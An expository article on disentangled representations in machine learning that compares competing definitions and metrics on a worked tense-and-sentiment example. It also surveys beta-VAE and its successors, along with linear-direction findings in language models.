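# Disentangled representations and whether language models learn them on their own

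## What it means for a representation to be disentangled

In machine learning, a representation is the list of numbers that a model computes from an input and then uses in its place. An image classifier, for example, turns a photograph into a few hundred or a few thousand numbers, and its last layer uses only those. A representation is disentangled if different parts of the list encode different sources of variation in the data. If a set of pictures differs in the size and position of an object, one part encodes size and another encodes position. Early work dealt mostly with images. Much of the recent work concerns language models, where the variables of interest include the tense and sentiment of a sentence, and researchers disagree about whether the separation exists at all.

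Most of the literature shares one account of how data are generated, which Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019) describe in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* as a two-step process. The first step randomly draws the values z of a small number of factors of variation, such as size and position. The second step produces the observation x, such as an image, from z. The learner sees only x and computes a code from it. Whether that code is disentangled depends on how it relates to z.

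This picture fits text less well, since writers do not pick "past tense, negative" at random and then fill in the words. Experimenters can generate text that way, though. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) generated 382,459 training sentences from a grammar with probabilities attached to its rules, so each sentence had known labels for voice, tense, sentiment and subject domain.

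In *Representation Learning*, Bengio, Courville and Vincent (2012) gave the best-known statement of the goal, which is that an intelligent system must learn to identify and disentangle the explanatory factors hidden in low-level sensory data. They distinguished this from learning invariant features, which deliberately discard information, as when a face recogniser ignores the lighting. A later task may need the discarded information, and the designer of a general-purpose representation seldom knows what the later tasks will be. They therefore advised disentangling as many factors as possible and discarding as little information as is practical. They left open how to turn this advice into a training criterion, and in 2019 Locatello and colleagues wrote that there was still no widely accepted formal definition. Several definitions are in use, and they give conflicting answers even for a problem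 with two factors.

### Three codes for tense and sentiment

Let t stand for tense, +1 for past and −1 for present, and let s stand for sentiment, +1 for positive and −1 for negative. The two are independent and each value is equally likely, so a quarter of all sentences fall into each combination. Suppose three models each reduce a sentence to two numbers:

- Code A is (t, s).
- Code B is ((t + s)/√2, (t − s)/√2).
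- Code C is (t, t·s).

| Sentence | Code A | Code B | Code C |
|---|---|---|---|
| past, positive | (1, 1) | (√2, 0) | (1, 1) |
| past, negative | (1, −1) | (0, √2) | (1, −1) |
| present, positive | (−1, 1) | (0, −√2) | (−1, −1) |
| present, negative | (−1, −1) | (−√2, 0) | (−1, 1) |

All the codes preserve the full information, because the four rows stay distinct in every column and anyone who knows the scheme can recover t and s. Code B is code A rotated by 45 degrees and mirrored. In code C, the second number records only whether tense and sentiment have the same sign, so a reader must multiply the two numbers to get the sentiment.

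### Four definitions

Locatello and colleagues report the common intuition that a change in one factor should change one element of the representation. Code A meets this standard. Code B does not, because changing the tense of a positive sentence changes both coordinates, from (√2, 0) to (0, −√2). Code C meets it only for sentiment, since a change of sentiment moves only the second coordinate but a change of tense moves both. A code that meets the standard for every factor is axis-aligned, meaning that each factor lies along a single coordinate axis.

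**Statistical independence.** Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) note in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs* that many researchers regard a code with statistically independent coordinates as a good starting point for a definition. The usual measure is total correlation, the divergence between the joint distribution of the coordinates and the product of their separate distributions. It is zero exactly when the coordinates are independent. Code A scores zero. Code C, which hides sentiment in a product, also scores zero, since knowing the tense of a sentence gives no hint about whether tense and sentiment agree. Code B, which only rotates the factors, fails the test with a score of one bit, because its coordinates are uncorrelated but whenever one is nonzero the other must be zero.

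Codes A and C have the same distribution, with a quarter of the probability on each corner of a square, so no statistic of the code alone can tell them apart. Locatello and colleagues proved much more generally that unsupervised disentangling is impossible without inductive biases. Independence may also be the wrong requirement for real text, where factors are correlated. If complaints are mostly about past events, for example, a code that accurately represents both tense and sentiment will have correlated coordinates.

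**Symmetry groups.** *Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations* (Higgins, Amos and colleagues, 2018), a theoretical paper from the AI company DeepMind, bases its definition on changes to the world rather than on a list of variables. Its example is a grid with one object that can move sideways, move up and down, and change colour. If the object moves off one edge, it reappears at the opposite one. These changes form a group, a set of operations that one can chain together and undo. The group splits into three subgroups, one for each kind of change.

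A representation f is disentangled with respect to that split if it meets two conditions. First, changing the world and then encoding it must give the same result as encoding it and then making the matching change to the code. Formally, f(g·w) = g·f(w) for every transformation g and world state w. Second, the space of codes must divide into independent subspaces, each affected by only one subgroup.

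The definition does not require the subspaces to line up with the coordinates or to have one dimension each. Colour may take up a single hue coordinate or three coordinates for red, green and blue. Under this definition, some transformations cannot be disentangled at all. Turning an object by 90 degrees about one axis and then about another gives a different result from doing it in the opposite order, so the group of rotations in three dimensions does not split into three independent rotations. Higgins and colleagues conclude that no representation can disentangle rotations about the three axes.

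In the example, the transformations are "flip the tense" and "flip the sentiment". Code B now passes because its component along the diagonal direction (1, 1)/√2 is t and its component along (1, −1)/√2 is s, so flipping the tense reverses the first component and leaves the second unchanged. Code C fails because flipping the tense reverses both coordinates, and therefore every direction in the plane, so no direction stays unchanged to represent sentiment.

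But if the basic changes are instead "flip both" and "flip the sentiment", code C passes perfectly while A and B fail. Higgins and colleagues acknowledge that a group may split in several ways, some of which mix position with colour. They call the useful split the natural one, assume that somebody supplies it, and suggest that an agent could discover it by acting on the world. Their definition is therefore enough to choose between A and B, but choosing between A and C still depends on a judgement about which changes count as basic.

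**Identifiability up to a named ambiguity.** This definition comes from independent component analysis, a family of methods for recovering source signals from mixtures of them. Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Guardians?*, put it as follows. If g produces the observation from the factors and the encoder f produces the code from the observation, then f identifies the factors up to a class of transformations when f∘g, the whole path from factors to code, belongs to that class. They list three standard classes:

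- reordering and rescaling of the factors;
- reordering followed by an invertible function of each factor separately;
- an arbitrary invertible linear map plus a shift (an affine map).

Code A falls in the narrowest class, and code B falls only in the affine one. Code C falls in none, since t·s is neither a function of one factor nor a weighted sum of the two. This approach is appealing because it lets us state what remains undetermined instead of answering yes or no. A theorem can then give conditions under which every model that fits the data must recover the factors up to that ambiguity.

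Statistical independence concerns the code alone, but the other three definitions depend on a list of factors, or of basic changes, that someone has already chosen. Joshi and colleagues use an electrical circuit to show that more than one such list can be correct. An engineer can measure ambient temperature, resistance, current and voltage separately, but temperature determines resistance, and current and resistance together determine voltage, so only two of the four can vary freely. An encoder that recovers all four and one that recovers only temperature and current are both right, at different levels of description. Tense and sentiment are likewise labels that people found convenient, and a model might divide text into other useful factors.

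### Putting numbers on it

When the true factors are known, researchers usually report a score. The three that matter most here are the mean correlation coefficient, DCI and the mutual information gap.

The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) is computed from the absolute correlation between every factor and every coordinate. The standard version, which *ICE-BeeM* (2020) sets out, pairs factors with coordinates one to one to maximize the average correlation, and that average is the score. Mueller and colleagues describe a looser version that takes the most strongly correlated coordinate for each factor, even if two factors pick the same one. The two versions give the same score for each of the three codes.

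Code A has an MCC of 1. In code B both coordinates have variance 1, and the correlation of t with the first is E[t(t + s)]/√2 = 1/√2, about 0.71. The other three pairs have the same absolute correlation, so the MCC is 0.71. In code C tense correlates perfectly with the first coordinate. Sentiment correlates with neither coordinate, because E[s·t] = 0 and E[s·(t·s)] = E[t] = 0. The MCC is the average of 1 and 0, which is 0.5.

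A different test is to fit a linear predictor of each factor from the whole code and report R², the share of variance that it explains. As *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (2025) explains, MCC tests recovery up to reordering, whereas R² tests recovery up to a linear map. Code B does perfectly here: adding its coordinates and dividing by √2 gives t, and subtracting them and dividing by √2 gives s. On code C the best linear predictor of sentiment is the constant 0. (A classifier that draws a straight line through the plane can get three of the four kinds of sentence right, but never all four.)

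DCI stands for disentanglement, completeness and informativeness. *DCI-ES* (Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues, 2022) describes how to calculate the three scores. The method trains a predictor of each factor from the code. R_ij is the relative importance of coordinate i in predicting factor j, scaled so that the importances for each factor sum to 1. To score a coordinate's disentanglement, the method rescales its row of importances to sum to 1 and subtracts the row's entropy from one, using logarithms to base K, the number of factors. The overall disentanglement score is the average over coordinates, weighted by each one's share of the total importance. Completeness applies the same calculation to the columns and measures how nearly one coordinate suffices for each factor. Informativeness is one minus the prediction error.

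For code A, the importance matrix has rows (1, 0) and (0, 1). Each row has zero entropy, so disentanglement is 1. For code B, the linear predictor gives both coordinates equal weight for both factors, so every entry is 1/2. Each row then has entropy 1, so disentanglement is 0. Completeness is also 0, but informativeness is 1.

Eastwood and colleagues point to this case, in which a linear predictor recovers the factors without error from an evenly mixed code that still gets the worst possible disentanglement score. This is partly why they add another measure, explicitness, which is high when simple predictors do as well as powerful ones. Code B has full informativeness and full explicitness, which by their analysis means it identifies the factors up to an invertible linear map.

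The mutual information gap (MIG), which Chen and colleagues introduced, needs no trained predictor. Mutual information measures how many bits of uncertainty about a factor are removed by knowing a coordinate. For each factor, MIG takes the mutual information of the most informative coordinate, subtracts that of the runner-up, and divides by the factor's entropy. It then averages the results over factors. The subtraction penalises rotated codes by design. In code B, each coordinate carries half a bit about tense and half a bit about sentiment, so every gap is zero. In code C, the gap is one bit for tense and zero for sentiment, because neither coordinate alone carries any information about sentiment.

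| | Code A | Code B | Code C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total correlation (bits) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| R² of a linear predictor, averaged | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| MCC | 1 | 0.71 | 0.5 |
| DCI disentanglement | 1 | 0 | 0.31 |
| MIG | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

(The DCI figure for code C assumes a nonlinear predictor that credits both coordinates equally for sentiment. A linear one finds no use for either.)

B scores higher than C on MCC and the linear predictor, but lower on MIG and DCI disentanglement. The disagreement is milder on trained image models, where Locatello and colleagues found that most of the scores they compared correlated with one another, strongly on some data sets and mildly on others. Still, saying that a model "scores well on disentanglement" means little without specifying the score.

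The scores are also imperfect measures. *Who Guards the Guardians?* tested them on hand-built codes, so any error had to come from the score rather than from poor training. MCC rises when the factors correlate. For example, if t is tense and s is sentiment, the coordinate 2t + s correlates with tense at 0.89 when the two factors are independent. When they correlate with each other at 0.9, the figure rises to 0.99, even though the coordinate is just as mixed.

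Small samples also inflate MCC. With half as many coordinates as examples, and as many factors as coordinates, a code of random noise scored 0.83. Joshi and colleagues advise distrusting MCC when there are fewer than about ten examples per coordinate. An activation with 4,096 entries would therefore need about 41,000 labelled examples.

MCC is also lower when a factor needs several coordinates. Higgins and colleagues propose storing each cyclic variable in their grid world as a point on a circle, which takes two real numbers, a cosine and a sine. Joshi and colleagues measured an MCC of about 0.85 for codes of this kind, even though the codes lose no information. A model that is disentangled by the symmetry definition can therefore look flawed when measured by MCC.

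DCI also has problems. *How to Not Measure Disentanglement* (2019) criticizes its use of entropy. A coordinate that reflects one factor well and all others equally poorly should score high, but DCI gave such a code 0.6. Joshi and colleagues found that DCI disentanglement for linearly mixed codes rose from about 0.42 to about 0.80 as the number of coordinates grew from 1.5 to 10 times the number of factors. This matters for methods that produce very long codes. R² performed best in their tests, though it cannot distinguish code A from code B. Their analysis does not cover discrete factors such as tense and sentiment, so the exact figures may not apply to language.

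### From coordinates to directions

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a vector. It then maintains a running vector at each token position, called the residual stream. Each layer reads from the stream and adds its output back. An activation is the vector the network computes at one layer for one position. The model computes probabilities for the next token from the final state of the stream. Basic training adjusts the weights to make the actual next token more probable, without using labels for properties such as tense or sentiment.

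An activation is a point in a space of several thousand dimensions. A direction in that space is a line through the origin, and the activation's component along it is a weighted sum of the coordinates. A subspace is the flat region that several directions span. To test whether activations contain information about tense, researchers usually train a probe, a small classifier (most often linear) that learns to predict tense from the activations for labelled sentences. If a linear probe works on sentences outside its training data, its weights give a direction that correlates with tense, though the model itself may not use that direction.

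The individual coordinates of the residual stream are not obviously the parts that matter, because layers read the stream through matrices. If one rotated every activation and applied the opposite rotation to the matrices, the model's predictions would stay the same, apart from some details of normalisation. Next-token prediction therefore gives little reason to prefer code A to code B, since a later layer can extract the tense from either with one weighted sum. Extracting sentiment from code C requires multiplying two inputs together, which no matrix can do. For this reason, "disentangled" has come to mean, in work on language models, that each factor has its own direction or subspace, and code B counts as a success by that definition.

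The idea is older than transformers. *Deep Learning of Representations* (2013) described a disentangled representation as one from which a linear transformation can recover the factors, ideally a transformation that depends on only a few elements of the representation.

Measurements on real models fit this shift. Mueller and colleagues trained linear probes on the activations of two fairly small language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. Each probe detected the concept value it had learned and stayed at chance on the other concepts. Sparse autoencoder codes got high DCI scores, but the raw coordinates of the same activations did not. The activations therefore behave roughly like code B. The sentences in the study came from an artificial grammar, and results on ordinary prose may be less tidy.

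Directions can also be used to control a feature. Adding (√2, √2) to code B turns any present-tense sentence into its past-tense counterpart without changing the sentiment: (0, −√2) becomes (√2, 0), and (−√2, 0) becomes (0, √2). No single vector does this in code C, because the change requires adding (2, 2) for a positive sentence and (2, −2) for a negative one. Steering means changing an activation along a chosen direction to see how the model's output changes. The outcome is far less certain in a real model than in this arithmetic, because many more layers process the altered vector before the model produces a word.

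### The positions

Researchers who follow beta-VAE, a method that compresses images into a short code under an extra penalty, hold that a network will separate the factors if its training encourages it to. Locatello and colleagues reply that this works only when the method's built-in assumptions happen to suit the data, and that nobody seems able to tell which models succeeded without using labels. Others think that language models need no such encouragement, because learning to predict the next token already gives each factor its own direction. Advocates of sparse autoencoders, which rewrite an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary, believe they can recover those directions without labels, even under superposition, when a layer stores more features than it has dimensions. Critics answer that the representations are not made of separate parts, or that the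 sparse methods impose their own divisions on them. Mueller and colleagues accept that the features look separate on correlational scores but find that steering one feature often changes several concepts. Some doubt that separation is worth pursuing, since Locatello and colleagues found no evidence that more disentangled codes let a model learn later tasks from fewer examples.

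## How beta-VAE and its successors build separation into training

In the tense-and-sentiment example, unlabelled data give a learner no basis for choosing code A over code C, so any preference has to come from the learner's design. Researchers in the beta-VAE tradition take this as a reason to choose the preference deliberately. They also think a fairly generic preference is enough, because the factors people care about tend to change an image in different ways and by different amounts, and a code that can hold only limited information may do best by storing them separately.

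An alternative is to train on labeled factors. Kim and Mnih (2018), in *Disentangling by Factorising*, object that labels are expensive, that people learn factors without them, and that human labels can be inconsistent or leave out factors that people find hard to identify. Missing factors are the most serious of these problems for language, since nobody has a complete list of the factors behind a text. Burgess, Higgins and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE*, add that representations trained for one task seem to overfit to it. A training objective that favors separation without specifying a task or factors would avoid both problems, if it worked.

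### The variational autoencoder

An autoencoder is a pair of networks trained together. The encoder compresses an input x into a short code z, and the decoder reconstructs x from z. Reconstruction alone does not favour any particular arrangement of the code, because the output stays the same if the encoder rotates every code and the decoder reverses the rotation.

The variational autoencoder (VAE), which Kingma and Welling introduced in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (2013), adds noise to the code and puts a price on information. For one image, a training step goes as follows:

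1. The encoder outputs a mean μ_j and a standard deviation σ_j for each latent j. Together they describe a Gaussian distribution over codes, q(z|x), which researchers call the posterior.
2. The program draws a code from that distribution by computing z_j = μ_j + σ_j·ε_j, where ε_j is fresh random noise with mean 0 and variance 1.
3. The decoder turns z into a probability distribution over images, p(x|z). Often this is a predicted image plus Gaussian noise of fixed variance in every pixel.
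4. The training algorithm scores the result and adjusts both networks. It can do so because z_j is a smooth function of μ_j and σ_j once the noise is drawn.

Ideally the score would be log p(x), the log probability that the whole model assigns to the image. Computing it means averaging over every possible code, which is impractical for a deep network. Training therefore maximizes a quantity that can never exceed it, the evidence lower bound (ELBO):

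ELBO = E_q[log p(x|z)] − KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)).

The first term increases with reconstruction accuracy. With Gaussian pixel noise of variance σ², it equals the negative squared error divided by 2σ², plus a constant. The second term is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log(q/p) under q, which is zero only when q and p are the same. The prior p(z) is a fixed distribution over codes in which every latent is an independent Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1.

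For Gaussians, the KL term is ½ Σ_j (μ_j² + σ_j² − log σ_j² − 1). A latent with μ_j = 0 and σ_j = 1 for every image adds nothing to this term, and its value is pure noise. If σ_j is instead 0.1 and the means vary around zero across images with a variance of 0.99, the latent adds an average of about 2.3 nats (a nat is 1.44 bits), roughly the information needed to tell ten positions apart.

### Beta as a limit on capacity

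Higgins, Matthey and colleagues made one change to this objective in *beta-VAE* (2017). They multiplied the KL term by a constant β:

E_q[log p(x|z)] − β·KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)).

When β is 1, beta-VAE is the ordinary VAE. Larger values usually separate the factors better, and Burgess and colleagues tried to explain why. They treat each latent as a noisy channel. The encoder sends the mean μ_j, and noise of size σ_j blurs it. More information gets through if the means for different images lie further apart or if the noise shrinks, and both raise the KL term. A higher β increases the penalty on each nat, so the code retains only information that improves the reconstruction enough to outweigh the penalty.

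The penalty on information first affects which images end up close together. When the penalty is high, the posteriors of different images overlap, and a code drawn for one image may be more typical of another. Confusing two images adds the least reconstruction error when they are similar, so training gives similar images neighbouring codes. Burgess and colleagues showed this with pictures of a blurry dot on a black background, in which only the dot's horizontal and vertical position varied. An ordinary VAE spread these two factors over four latents, and in some places a small change in the code made the dot jump or produced two dots. With β = 150, the model used two latents, and small changes moved the dot smoothly.

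Smoothness still does not determine the axes, since a rotated code is just as smooth. To explain what does, Burgess and colleagues argue that the factors differ in how much they help the model reconstruct images. Their main test used dSprites, a standard data set of 737,280 black-and-white images, each 64 pixels square and showing one white shape. The set contains every combination of 3 shapes, 6 sizes, 40 orientations, 32 horizontal positions and 32 vertical positions, so the factors are exactly independent and the experimenter knows all their values.

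In this test the decoder received the true factors, each with its own learned amount of noise, while the total information allowed rose from 0.5 to 25 nats. Below about 5 nats, all the capacity went to the two position factors. This makes sense, because drawing a shape a few pixels off makes almost every pixel along its edge wrong. Size began to receive capacity at around 6 nats, and the reconstructions began to show shape at 15.4 nats and orientation at 23.8. The experiment is good evidence that the factors differ in how much they help pixel-by-pixel reconstruction, but weaker evidence about what an encoder would discover, because the model started with the factors already separated.

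Burgess and colleagues then applied the same schedule to a real beta-VAE. They replaced the fixed β with a penalty on the distance between the KL term and a target C, and raised C from 0 to 25 nats over 100,000 training steps. On a coloured version of dSprites, different latents controlled position, size, shape, rotation and colour, and the reconstructions were sharp. They supported this with pictures of what happens when one latent changes, but gave no scores over many training runs.

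### Why the latents line up with the axes

The standard Gaussian prior is the same in every direction, so it cannot favour one set of axes. Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius (2018), in *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)*, proved that rotating the code leaves the ELBO unchanged if the posterior and decoder are rotated to match. A restriction in step 1 breaks this symmetry. The encoder outputs a separate σ_j for each latent and no correlations, so the noise must be independent across latents (the posterior has a diagonal covariance matrix). Rolínek and colleagues assume that designers adopted this restriction mainly for computational convenience, hence the "accident" in their title.

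The paper illustrates the effect with a decoder that turns two latents x and y into the three outputs 4x + y, −3x + y and 5x − y. Noise in x disturbs the output much more than noise in y, with squared effects of 50 and 3. The encoder can therefore encode x precisely and let y be noisy. If the code rotates by 45 degrees, the squared effects become 30.5 and 22.5, and both latents need fairly high precision. For the same total budget, the smallest achievable squared disturbance rises from 24.5 to 52.4.

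Training therefore favours a rotation in which the latents differ as much as possible in their effect on the output, which makes those effects perpendicular. This closely resembles principal component analysis (PCA), a much older method that finds the direction along which the data vary most, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variance, and so on.

When the encoder and decoder are both linear, one can solve the problem exactly. Take a principal direction along which the data have variance v, and set the decoder's noise variance to 1. Let the encoder multiply the data by w and add noise of variance s², and let the decoder multiply the result by u. The average loss is

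½[(1 − uw)²v + u²s²] + (β/2)[w²v + s² − 1 − log s²].

Setting the derivatives to zero gives s² = β/v, w = u/v and u² = v − β. The last equation has a nonzero solution only if v is greater than β. Otherwise the optimum is u = w = 0 and s² = 1, and the latent transmits nothing. A latent in use transmits ½ log(v/β), and the expected squared error along its direction is β. A direction with no latent in use has an error of v, its full variance.

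Suppose the data have variances 4, 2 and 0.5 in three perpendicular directions, and the model has three latents.

| Variance of direction | Bits sent, β = 1 | Squared error, β = 1 | Bits sent, β = 3 | Squared error, β = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0.21 | 3 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Total | 1.5 | 2.5 | 0.21 | 5.5 |

Raising β from 1 to 3 reduces the number of latents in use from two to one. It also weakens the remaining latent, so the average reconstruction along the first direction shrinks from 75% of the true value to 25%. The total error more than doubles, to 5.5 out of a total variance of 6.5. This illustrates the standard complaint about beta-VAE, that the pressure meant to organize the code also removes information from it.

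*Posterior Collapse of a Linear Latent Variable Model* (Wang and Ziyin, 2022) derived the same threshold for a more general linear model, with β multiplied by the decoder's noise variance when that variance is not 1. The result also predicted the behaviour of small nonlinear networks. For MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the predicted last threshold was 5.12, and the trained model lost all its latents at a β of around 5.

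Because only the product of β and the noise variance matters for this threshold, a modest β with a noisy decoder can leave as many latents unused as a large β with a precise one. Lucas, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Don't Blame the ELBO! A Linear VAE Perspective on Posterior Collapse*, saw this in nonlinear MNIST models with 200 latents and β fixed at 1. About 90% of the latents went unused when the noise variance was 10, 27% when it was 1, and 3% when it was 0.1. Values of β from different papers are therefore hard to compare. Burgess and colleagues used 150 for their moving dot, and Rolínek and colleagues used 0.0001 for a small linear data set.

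The same example shows how much rotation lowers the ELBO when β is 1. Here W is the decoder's matrix for the two active latents, and M = WᵀW + I. Lucas and colleagues show that, once the encoder has adapted to W, the ELBO falls short of log p(x) by ½ log(d / det M), where d is the product of M's diagonal entries. Before rotation, M is diagonal with entries 4 and 2, so the shortfall is zero. After a 45-degree rotation, the diagonal entries are both 3 but the determinant is still 8, so the shortfall is ½ log(9/8), about 0.06 nats per example. This small shortfall is enough to make the unrotated code the unique optimum, apart from the order and signs of the latents. If both variances were 4, M would be four times the identity matrix at every angle, and the shortfall would stay at zero.

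Lucas and colleagues prove that a linear VAE recovers the individual principal components when their variances are distinct. Wang and Ziyin's formula for the optimum includes an arbitrary rotation of the latents, but the rotation cannot in general be arbitrary when the latents have different noise levels, because it then affects how much noise reaches the output.

Rolínek and colleagues found the same dependence on unequal variances in experiments. They trained linear beta-VAEs on data with two known factors and scored them with a variant of the mutual information gap. When the two factors had the same scale, the average score was 0.51, and the learned axes ended up at different angles in different training runs. Stretching one factor by 1.2 raised the score to 0.76, and by 1.5 to 0.98.

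For nonlinear networks, their theorem is only local. Small changes in different latents should produce perpendicular changes in the image, and the proof relies on a simplified version of the loss. They therefore checked it with a control, a beta-VAE whose encoder could output correlated noise. On dSprites, the usual beta-VAE scored 0.33 and the control scored 0.12, close to the 0.09 of a plain autoencoder. The restriction to uncorrelated noise evidently accounts for much of the beta-VAE's higher score. But 0.33 is still low, so even with the restriction the model was far from separating all five factors.

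The PCA account partly supports the case for priors. It shows concretely how a model without labels can settle on particular axes, and it explains why position and size are easy to separate. But the mechanism depends on variance, not directly on the factors. If tense and sentiment altered some data by equal amounts in perpendicular directions, a linear beta-VAE would be as likely to produce code B as code A.

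### Penalizing dependence alone

Beta-VAE's successors start from the observation that the KL term mixes several costs. Let q(z) be the distribution of codes over the whole data set, which is the average of q(z|x) over all images, and let q(z_j) be the distribution of latent j alone. Inside the logarithm, one can multiply and divide by q(z) and by the product of the q(z_j). Averaged over images, the KL term then becomes the sum of three parts:

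- **mutual information**, I(x; z), which measures how much the code reveals about the image;
- **total correlation**, KL(q(z) ‖ Π_j q(z_j)), here taken across the latents;
- **per-latent KL**, Σ_j KL(q(z_j) ‖ p(z_j)), which measures how far each latent on its own departs from the standard Gaussian.

Beta-VAE multiplies the whole KL term by β, which strengthens the penalty on mutual information between the input and the latent variables as well as the penalty on dependence among those variables. Kim and Mnih argue that only the pressure towards independence should help disentangling, and that penalising mutual information removes details the decoder needs. If they are right, much of beta-VAE's loss of reconstruction quality is avoidable. Their FactorVAE keeps the ordinary ELBO and subtracts γ times the total correlation, which measures dependence among the latent variables.

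The difficulty is to compute it. Evaluating q(z) for a single code requires a pass through the entire data set, and simple estimates from a small batch did not work for them. They therefore used a second network, called a discriminator, in a procedure known as the density-ratio trick:

1. Encode a batch of images and draw a code for each. These codes are samples from q(z).
2. Take another batch of codes and shuffle each latent separately across it, so that one code might combine latent 1 from the third image with latent 2 from the ninth. Shuffling destroys any dependence between latents but keeps the distribution of each, so the results approximate samples from the product of the q(z_j).
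3. Train the discriminator to output D(z), the probability that a code is unshuffled.
4. Average log(D(z)/(1 − D(z))) over unshuffled codes. For a perfect discriminator this equals the total correlation. Add γ times the average to the VAE's loss, and update the VAE.

If the latents are independent, shuffling them doesn't change their joint distribution, so the discriminator can do no better than chance (D = ½) and the penalty is zero. The discriminator consistently underestimated the total correlation. The true total correlation still fell during training, and fell further with larger γ, so the training signal was usable.

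Chen and colleagues reached almost the same objective with beta-TCVAE. They split the KL term as above and put the extra weight β only on the total correlation. Since the ordinary ELBO already includes that term once, beta-TCVAE with weight β has the same ideal objective as FactorVAE with γ = β − 1. Beta-TCVAE estimates the total correlation by approximating q(z) from the current batch with suitable weights, so it doesn't need the discriminator that FactorVAE uses.

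DIP-VAE (2018), by Kumar, Sattigeri and Balakrishnan, uses a simpler penalty that pushes the off-diagonal entries of the latents' covariance matrix towards 0 and the diagonal entries towards 1. One version computes the covariance from the encoder's means and another from the sampled codes. This takes little compute and needs no extra network, but covariance captures only linear dependence. The penalty would therefore be zero for both code A and code B, whereas beta-TCVAE and FactorVAE can penalize the rotation.

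Penalizing dependence therefore partly fills the gap in the PCA account. When two factors have equal variance, the diagonal posterior does not favor any rotation, but a penalty on total correlation still can, provided the factors are not Gaussian. (Two independent Gaussian factors of equal variance stay independent under every rotation.) Neither penalty can separate code A from code C, where sentiment is stored as a product. Zero total correlation also does not guarantee that the code contains any information, since, as Kim and Mnih note, latents that are pure noise are perfectly independent. The failure on code C is a case of Locatello and colleagues' impossibility result, and they trained over 12,000 models to see how much it mattered in practice.

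InfoGAN, a 2016 method, rewards information, whereas beta-VAE penalizes it. It builds on generative adversarial networks, in which a generator turns random numbers into images and a discriminator learns to tell those images from real ones. InfoGAN sets aside some of the random numbers as a code and rewards the generator when the code is easy to recover from the image. This should encourage the generator to make the code visibly affect the image. The code can include discrete variables, which suit factors such as shape.

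The original version was unstable to train. Kim and Mnih tested a more stable variant on dSprites, with four continuous code variables and one three-way variable for the shapes. This variant captured only size, and the variable meant for shape also encoded some information about position. Kim and Mnih had not tuned the networks' architecture extensively, so the comparison may understate what the method can do. But the VAE-based methods worked without such tuning, which is an advantage.

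### How well it works on dSprites

Because the factors of dSprites are known, a researcher can test a model by holding one factor fixed. Kim and Mnih choose a factor, generate images in which it stays constant while the others vary at random, and encode them. They divide each latent by its standard deviation across the dataset and note which latent varies least. A majority-vote classifier then predicts the fixed factor from that latent's index, and the classifier's accuracy is the code's score. A perfectly disentangled code scores 1, because the latent for the fixed factor does not vary.

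"Disentangling by Factorising", the paper that introduced FactorVAE, proposed a new measure of disentanglement because the one published with beta-VAE had a serious flaw. The older measure trained a linear classifier to tell which factor two images shared from the differences between their codes. If the codes left out one factor, the classifier could still identify it by elimination. The paper describes a beta-VAE that represented position and size but had no latent for orientation, and still scored 100% when shape was left out of the test.

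On the new measure, beta-VAE's best average score over ten training runs was about 0.73, at β = 4, and FactorVAE's was about 0.82, at γ = 40. Both settings had roughly the same reconstruction error, so FactorVAE's advantage did not come from encoding more information. This comparison is the best direct evidence that training should penalize dependence rather than information in general. FactorVAE also separated the factors much better than an ordinary VAE, with hardly any loss of reconstruction quality.

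The averages obscure differences between factors. Both methods could find horizontal position, vertical position and size. They had trouble with orientation and shape, beta-VAE especially, and neither captured shape reliably. Kim and Mnih attribute the trouble with shape partly to using continuous Gaussian latents for a factor with three discrete values. Burgess and colleagues' experiment suggests another reason, since their model allocated capacity to shape and orientation last.

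Results were better on 3D Shapes, a set of 480,000 coloured scenes with six known factors. The best models of both kinds scored 1.00, and FactorVAE's reconstruction error was slightly lower at the settings with the best average scores (3,515 against 3,570). However, both methods had difficulty separating shape from size across many training runs. A good run shows that the preference is compatible with the right answer. If another run with the same settings fails, the preference is too weak to guarantee that answer, and a user without labels needs some other way to tell which run succeeded.

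The choice of score also matters. Rolínek and colleagues' 0.33 and Kim and Mnih's 0.73 both come from beta-VAEs trained on dSprites with β = 4, but the network architectures differed, and so did what the scores measured. Kim and Mnih's score is based only on which latent varies least when a factor is fixed, while Rolínek and colleagues' score also penalizes a code that spreads one factor over several latents. Kim and Mnih found a correlation of only 0.40 between their score and the original beta-VAE score.

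### Faces, neurons and sentences

The datasets without known factors mostly showed a single kind of object each. Kim and Mnih trained on 86,366 rendered chairs, 239,840 synthetic faces and 202,599 cropped photographs of celebrities, all at 64 by 64 pixels. Because the factors were unknown, the only available test was to change one latent at a time and look at the output. The changes often made sense to a viewer. For example, a beta-VAE trained on the celebrity photographs had a latent that turned the head from side to side. For chairs, Burgess and colleagues saw latents that seemed to control size, viewing angle and the style of legs and backs, but they admitted that it was unclear what the right axes should be.

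Kim and Mnih acknowledge that this evidence is weaker than a score. A fair comparison would need many images, many training runs and some safeguard against viewers seeing what they expect. The photographs also leave out most of what makes ordinary scenes difficult, such as multiple objects, objects that hide one another, and factors that exist only in some images. A fixed list of independent latents has no natural way to represent the colour of a second chair that may or may not be present.

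Supporters have also looked for evidence in the brain. *Unsupervised Deep Learning Identifies Semantic Disentanglement in Single Inferotemporal Face Patch Neurons* (Higgins, Chang and colleagues, 2021) compared the latents of a beta-VAE trained on faces with the responses of single neurons in a face-selective part of the macaque visual cortex. Individual neurons matched individual latents more closely than they matched the units of alternative models, including deep face classifiers and a handcrafted model of face shape and appearance. The researchers could also use the responses of a handful of neurons to reconstruct faces that were new to the model.

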